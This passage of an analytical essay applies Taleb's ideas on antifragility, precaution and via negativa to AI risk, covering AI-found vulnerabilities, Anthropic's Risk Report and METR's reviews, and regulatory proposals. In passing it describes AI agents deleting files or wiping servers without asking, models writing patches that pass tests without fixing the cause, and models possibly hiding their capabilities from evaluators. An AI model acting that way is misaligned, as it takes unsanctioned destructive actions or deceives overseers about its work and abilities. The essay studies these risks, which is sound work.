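The examples are hypothetical and chosen with hindsight. A fair test would also count the unpromising applicants who would have done badly, and the discoveries that good software might suggest. The concern is more convincing at scale. One company with a cautious hiring program does little harm, but if every company uses a similar one, the same people may find no job anywhere. Loi and van der Plas blame short-sighted markets and an ethics too focused on preventing harm. They don't blame the technology itself, since some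 kinds of machine learning favour exploration.

### Failures that leave nobody to learn

The restaurant industry can survive thousands of failures because each restaurant mostly fails on its own. In a passage that Loi and van der Plas quote, Taleb says that overconfidence helps the economy, provided that one business's failure does not affect others. AI systems often fail to meet this condition because many copies of one model can share a fault.

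A system also has to survive the failures it learns from. If one failure in twenty is fatal and a system needs thirty failures to become safe, it has about a 21% chance of lasting that long. In the server example, the agent would learn about the danger from the first wipe, but the loss would cancel out the gains from 125 careful updates.

The usual answer is to learn from small failures, which works when small and large failures have the same cause. If an agent deletes a test file without asking, that is a good warning that it may delete real records. But if a large failure comes from a mechanism that small ones never trigger, even years of small failures provide no information about it.

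Jin recognises much of this in an appendix on safety-critical uses, which says that it is hard to know how much stress is safe, that a system may learn nothing from too little, and that the controlled experiments antifragility depends on may be impossible. Jin recommends simulations, gradual introduction in low-risk parts of a system, and more study of past failures. These are sensible steps, but they limit antifragility to failures that people can tolerate.

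### Testing a system that keeps changing

An AI that constantly adapts is also harder to test. Showing that a system has four nines of reliability, meaning a failure rate below 0.01%, takes 30,000 trials, or a month of testing at 1,000 trials a day. If the system changes every night, the tester never gets more than 1,000 trials of the same version. Those trials can at most support a claim that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, however many years the testing continues.

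This is somewhat too strict, because a small update doesn't make all the earlier evidence worthless. But the tester would have to show that the update had only small effects, and Tay's behaviour changed drastically within a day.

Jin and Lee prefer systems that adapt in near real time, and criticise fixing faults between versions as "whack-a-mole". But separate versions let testers examine a system that isn't changing, and let developers go back to an earlier version if an update goes wrong. Jin and Lee also list among the risks of their approach that highly adaptive AI may develop in uncertain ways, particularly if its values don't quite match human ones. For dangerous systems, it seems safer to keep each version fixed while it is in use and have the organisation do the learning between versions.

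### Finding faults faster than people can fix them

An organisation gains from discovering a fault only if someone repairs it. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its Claude models to find security flaws in important software. Anthropic publishes a ledger of the results for open-source projects. The security firm VulnCheck examined the figures for November 2 in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Claude had produced 37,966 findings, and the ledger listed 7,349 of them.

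*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives VulnCheck's breakdown of 5,276 flaws, excluding duplicates and withdrawn entries. Of these, 217 had the status "fixed", Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers, and it had not yet reported the remaining 193. Between September 8 and November 2, the total number of findings grew by about 215 a day, while the number with "fixed" status grew by 15 over the whole period.

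These figures make the repairs look slower than they are. On its own dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counts 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported, or about 12%. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German website KIberblick, explains that the 217 are the part of those 629 with "fixed" status in the ledger. It also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and that the ledger leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and patch in their own software. Anthropic had added more than 60% of the ledger's entries since September 8, so many maintainers had little time to respond. Even so, most of the reported flaws had no known patch.

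Much of the delay comes from checking. Anthropic acknowledged in October, in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. By November, it had sent maintainers 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without a check by an outside security firm. This shifts the checking to maintainers, who may have even less time for it. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, assessed 25 of 34 such reports, rejecting 19 and confirming six as low-severity flaws.

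In Jin and Lee's terms, the community's picture of the world improves while its policy stays the same, so the gap doesn't close. AI could help by also writing the repairs. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, tried this with ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious and complex flaws. The models rarely produced a complete repair. They often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or wrote code that passed the tests without removing the cause, and sometimes they changed how the program behaved. Six difficult flaws are a small sample, and newer models may do better.

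KIberblick runs a much smaller search and reports that maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it found in 15 projects. It checks every finding before sending it to a maintainer with evidence, which limits how many it can report. Anthropic could slow its search in the same way, but attackers could still find the flaws it left undiscovered.

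## What do via negativa, iatrogenics and precaution recommend for AI?

People can learn from failures only if they survive them. For dangers that could cause ruin, Taleb turns to precaution and asks who must prove what before anyone takes the risk.

### Taleb's precautionary principle

Most versions of the precautionary principle are broad. The Wingspread declaration of 1998, which The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) quotes in an opinion piece on AI, calls for precaution whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even before scientists have established cause and effect. It puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Read literally, this wording covers nearly every new drug and power station.

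Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, keep the burden of proof but apply the rule only where harm could spread through the whole system and has fat tails, so that it could end in ruin. In those cases, they say, nobody should act without "scientific near-certainty" of safety. For harm that would stay local or has thin tails, they recommend ordinary risk management, which weighs costs against benefits.

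Taleb and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle does not apply to nuclear power, at least in small amounts. A reactor accident can do great damage, but on a much smaller than global scale, and researchers have studied the risks extensively. They do apply the principle to genetically modified crops, because the plants can spread and breed with wild relatives, and nobody can then undo the change.

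Their case for shifting the burden of proof starts from how long harm lasts. They count harm as destruction added up over time, so permanent destruction is infinitely bad. Any nonzero chance of it then outweighs every finite benefit, and cost-benefit analysis stops working. Evidence can't settle the matter either, because it arrives only with the ruin itself, whereas after a local disaster people elsewhere can learn from it. Doubts about scientific models call for more caution, because a less certain forecast leaves more room for extreme outcomes.

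However, if ruin is an infinite loss and every non-zero probability of it counts, the principle would forbid even scratching one's nose, in case the movement set off a chain of events that ended life on Earth. Taleb and colleagues reply that nature has survived trillions of small disturbances, so the danger from one more is practically zero. But no new technology has a record like that, and somebody still has to judge which of its risks are real. The NESS, a sceptics' website, similarly objects that the case against genetically modified crops still depends on how risky one thinks a particular crop is.

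### Does the principle cover AI?

Taleb's reported remarks on AI are few, and they concern the stock market. investingLive's *Nassim Taleb warns that markets are more vulnerable now* (2024) reports that in October 2024 he compared the AI boom to the dot-com era and doubted that today's leaders would stay dominant. In January 2025 the rise of DeepSeek, a cheaper Chinese rival to American AI companies, cut the chipmaker Nvidia's market value by $589 billion in one day. Taleb called this only the beginning of an adjustment to reality, Fortune (2025) reported. In a February 2026 interview, summarised in The Asia Business Daily's *AI Boom Nearing Its End*, he called the AI rally fragile and warned of bankruptcies among software companies. None of these remarks applies the precautionary principle to AI, and thinking that AI shares are overpriced doesn't imply any view about whether AI is dangerous.

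The 2014 paper offers a test for whether a harm could spread. Taleb and colleagues think analysts can tell by studying how a system is connected, even if they can't say what the harm would be. Most current uses of AI would probably pass. If a program misreads X-rays, it harms only patients at the hospitals that use it. An agent that could copy itself onto other computers, or help someone make a contagious pathogen, would be a systemic risk. Scale also matters, as it does with nuclear power. A model that one company uses is a local risk, but it may become a systemic one when a whole economy depends on it.

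The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, reaches a similar position without assuming infinite losses. Price argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. If the bar falls in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident that kills all eight billion people must be 80 million times less likely than one that kills a hundred before we can ignore it. Published guesses about AI are far higher than that, as in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Such figures are only personal estimates, but under Price's rule we can't safely ignore the risk unless someone can show that it is tiny.

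### Waiting for evidence

Hendrycks's textbook rejects what it calls the delay fallacy, the belief that it is always wise to gather more information before acting. Waiting is often wise when risks have thin tails, but when they have fat tails, people who wait may learn little about the extremes and stay unprepared. For example, when COVID-19 arrived, governments that had ignored epidemiologists' warnings all tried to buy protective equipment at once and found a shortage. Because the fallacy concerns delay in taking precautions, the textbook recommends both starting safety research now and not releasing AI on a large scale too early.

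It also warns against treating a lack of evidence of danger as proof of safety. The lack of evidence is more reassuring if signs of danger would probably have turned up by now. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous. If a test exposes half of the dangerous ones, a clean result lowers the chance that a given model is dangerous from 10% to about 5%. If the test exposes only a tenth of them, the chance falls to about 9%.

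Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the risk of catastrophe from the company's own models, including from misalignment, where an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. Part of Anthropic's argument is that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the new ones. Taken alone, this is how Taleb's turkey reasoned about the farmer. Anthropic also relies on tests and training experiments, and it admits that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

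In October METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

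This reasoning mostly avoids the mistake the textbook describes. If a model fails at a task even when people try hard to make it succeed, that is direct evidence of a limit, and better evidence than the absence of a disaster so far. It is weaker evidence if the model can hide what it can do, a possibility Anthropic lists among the report's limitations. But the evidence is reassuring only while the limits remain. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is severely misaligned, and a misaligned model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall risk is 1 in 20,000. If the next model is equally likely to be misaligned but, if misaligned, a hundred times more likely to cause a catastrophe, the risk rises to 1 in 200.

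This margin shows signs of shrinking. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that AI speeds up research, including research on AI itself. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That they may have crossed it unnoticed weakens the case for waiting for clearer evidence.

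If Taleb's principle covers these models, the report fails the test even though the reviewers accepted its conclusion, because "low" falls well short of near-certainty. It might pass under ordinary risk management. The principle also requires that someone other than the developer can inspect the proof, and here outsiders could inspect only part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues worked from the report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. METR's evaluators had much more access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

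### Five principles for regulators

In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), the legal scholar Noam Kolt cites Taleb and proposes five principles of "algorithmic preparedness" to guide lawmakers in addressing large, unexpected harms from AI.

The first is anticipation, which means that regulators should try to prevent large-scale harm, since compensation can't undo a catastrophe. This is hard because of a dilemma David Collingridge described. While a technology is young and easy to change, nobody knows its effects, and by the time the effects are clear, society depends on it. To address this, Kolt suggests that governments could get better information by measuring the abilities of new systems themselves, requiring developers to disclose audits, and protecting whistleblowers.

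Diversification means using several kinds of rule that are unlikely to fail together. Chip makers and cloud companies could vet their customers, developers could pay a safety tax, and several regulators could compete. Taleb and colleagues similarly advise spreading pollution over many unrelated sources, so that one mistaken judgement can't ruin everything. Kolt also likes the idea of private auditors competing for AI companies' business. That seems risky, because a company might choose the most lenient auditor.

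Kolt's third principle, scalability, is that rules should keep working as AI systems become faster and more numerous. Requirements for human oversight scale poorly because there will never be enough people to check every decision, so Kolt wants investment in automated auditing. The fourth principle, experimentation, means testing the rules themselves. A regulator could pay people who find flaws in AI systems, vary the rewards at random to see which work best, and plant a few flaws to check whether anyone finds them.

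The last principle is to give worst cases more weight in cost-benefit analysis. Kolt rejects the precautionary principle in its general form because it leaves out what people lose by not using a technology, and because regulation can do harm. Some pandemic lockdowns, for example, reduced access to healthcare. Kolt prefers the maximin rule, which is to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommends this rule when nobody can put probabilities on the outcomes.

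In many cases maximin and Taleb's principle give the same answer. If the worst result of releasing a system is extinction and the worst result of holding it back is ten years of slower medical progress, both rules favour holding it back. They differ on lesser harms, for which Taleb uses cost-benefit analysis. Maximin gives no answer if both choices could end in extinction.

Kolt also criticises the European Union's AI Act, then a draft, for protecting individual consumers more than society. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, describes the Act as an official application of the precautionary principle to AI. If Kolt is right, the draft hardly applied Taleb's version of the principle, which leaves harm to individual consumers to ordinary risk management.

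Taleb might also object to how much Kolt proposes to add. New regulators, auditing firms and AI systems that audit other AI systems can each fail in ways nobody foresaw.

### Removing the hazard

When there is a threat of ruin, Taleb and colleagues want to prevent it via negativa, by removing whatever creates the threat. They also accept barriers that stop shocks from spreading. They oppose warding off one danger with a further intervention, because its side effects, which they again call "iatrogenics", may create new systemic risks.

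Safety engineers had the first idea long before Taleb wrote about it. In 1978 the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz published an article with the title *What you don't have, can't leak*. A factory that stores no poisonous gas needs no plan for a gas leak. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite Kletz, not Taleb, when they define an inherent hazard as one that comes with the system itself. They break risk down into three factors:

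Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

A chemical company can use safer substances, build its plant far from towns or give workers protective clothing. The multiplication sign is only a loose way of showing that the factors interact, but it explains the appeal of Kletz's title. If the hazard is zero, the other two factors no longer matter.

For AI, the nearest equivalent among the paper's design principles is least privilege, which means giving a system only the permissions its task requires. An agent without access to a company's bank account can't empty it, whether the agent is misaligned, confused or controlled by an attacker. Removing permissions therefore helps against unknown unknowns, since nobody has to predict why the agent would misbehave. It also makes the agent less useful, because much of an AI agent's value comes from what it has permission to do.

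Hendrycks's textbook gives examples of iatrogenics, though the passage doesn't use the word or draw on Taleb's work. In the 1930s Australians imported cane toads to eat the beetles destroying their sugarcane, but the toads poisoned native animals and became a pest themselves. When Mexico City let people drive only on certain days of the week, many bought a second car, often an older and dirtier one, and emissions rose above their earlier level. The textbook concludes that people should approach AI safety with humility and change the conditions that shape a system, for instance by easing the competition that leads AI companies to cut corners, rather than push against the system itself.

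But some of the examples count against via negativa as a general rule. Mao Zedong's 1958 campaign removed sparrows because they ate grain. Sparrows also ate locusts, and the surge in locusts probably contributed to a famine in which tens of millions of people died. Smallpox disappeared because of a huge intervention, a worldwide vaccination programme.

Taleb could answer that sparrows had long been part of the ecosystem and that the campaign against them was new. The rule would then be to remove recent additions and leave old, tested parts alone. This favours not building dangerous AI. It helps much less once hospitals and power grids depend on AI, because switching it off would then be a drastic intervention too, so Collingridge's dilemma applies to removing a technology as much as to regulating it.

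### When safety research speeds up AI

Safety research can have side effects. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that a method meant to make AI safer may also make it more capable, which they call a capabilities externality. Training a model to be more truthful, for example, may mostly consist of teaching it more facts. They would rather researchers work on honesty (whether a model asserts what it believes) and calibration (whether its confidence matches how often it is right). They don't cite Taleb for this argument either.

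They propose that researchers measure how much a method improves both a safety score and general abilities, such as accuracy at recognising images. Suppose that among ordinary models, each extra point of accuracy comes with half a point on a safety test. A new method adds 10 points of safety and 16 points of accuracy. The accuracy alone would account for 8 of the 10 safety points, so the model is only 2 points safer than an ordinary model with the same accuracy. A method that added 5 points of safety and no accuracy would contribute more to safety.

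This is a sensible check, but it can miss side effects that take years to appear. A method may leave a model's scores on every ability test unchanged and still make the model pleasant enough to sell, which brings in money for building a stronger one. A capabilities externality isn't necessarily iatrogenic in Taleb's sense, which requires the harm to exceed the benefit. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that greater capability can help or harm safety.

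They considered the objection that well-meaning developers must advance capabilities to stay ahead of careless ones. In 2022 they found it highly dubious that anyone could reliably keep such a lead, and thought the resources might do more good in safety research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still defends a version of the strategy of staying ahead. In a reply reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he argues that a company can raise the whole industry's standards much more effectively if it is at the frontier. As evidence, he lists costly choices Anthropic has made, including strong safeguards against biological weapons and support for a state safety law.

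Benton (2026) disagrees in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, arguing that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety and that humanity may not survive the transition to AI that is smarter than people. Both views could be partly right, since a company can improve its rivals' standards and also make them hurry. We can't tell which effect is larger by measuring one research method at a time.

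### Does precaution favour delay?

On the simplest reading of Taleb's principle, nobody should build an AI that could cause ruin until its developer has shown it to be safe. Taleb and colleagues write that obstruction and inaction are important strategies when self-interested people rush into experiments that could ruin everyone. Benton's description of companies racing towards superintelligence closely fits that situation.

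Taleb's distrust of intervention can also support people who want the government to stay out of AI. A reply to the historian Yuval Noah Harari on Econlib, an economics website, compares trust in the state's judgement of AI with the views of Rexford Tugwell, an adviser to Franklin Roosevelt. In 1932 Tugwell wanted planners to foresee new industries and approve them before anyone could enter. The reply argues that trial and error produces more than planners can imagine. No planner had foreseen the car industry, for example, and an official in 1890 would probably have seen little need for it.

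The best reply is Taleb's own distinction between local harm and ruin. Each car crash does local harm, so society could let people experiment with cars. The example is a strong argument against licensing every chatbot, but a weak one against restricting systems that could cause irreversible harm everywhere. A ban is meant to remove a hazard, but enforcing it takes inspectors, control over computer chips and perhaps an international authority. Most mistakes by such bodies would be recoverable, which is a reason to accept them, but an authority powerful enough to control AI worldwide might itself be a systemic risk.

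A harder objection is that delay can kill people too. Kolt points out that AI could bring unprecedented scientific gains and that heavy restrictions could hold back tools for making AI safer. Taleb and colleagues faced a similar argument about famine and genetically modified crops. They compared it to urging people to play Russian roulette to get out of poverty, and said there were simpler ways to feed people, such as burning less corn as fuel. The comparison works if the benefits are finite and available by other means. It is little help to someone with a disease that only faster research could cure in time, and the principle gives that person's life no weight against even a small risk of ruin.

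The Russian roulette reply fails if delay also carries a risk of ruin. Both choices then risk an infinite loss, so the better one is whichever makes ruin less likely. If other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and advanced AI would eliminate them, waiting ten years for it lowers humanity's chance of survival by about one percentage point. The wait is worth it if it cuts the risk from AI from 10% to 8%, but not if it cuts it from 1% to 0.5%.

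These numbers are invented, and real estimates would be little better than guesses, but they show that the case for delay depends on what people would do with the time. Ten years of safety research could lower the risk a great deal, but if one careful company stops while its rivals continue, the risk might rise. A pause that bound every company would avoid that problem but would need the strongest enforcement.
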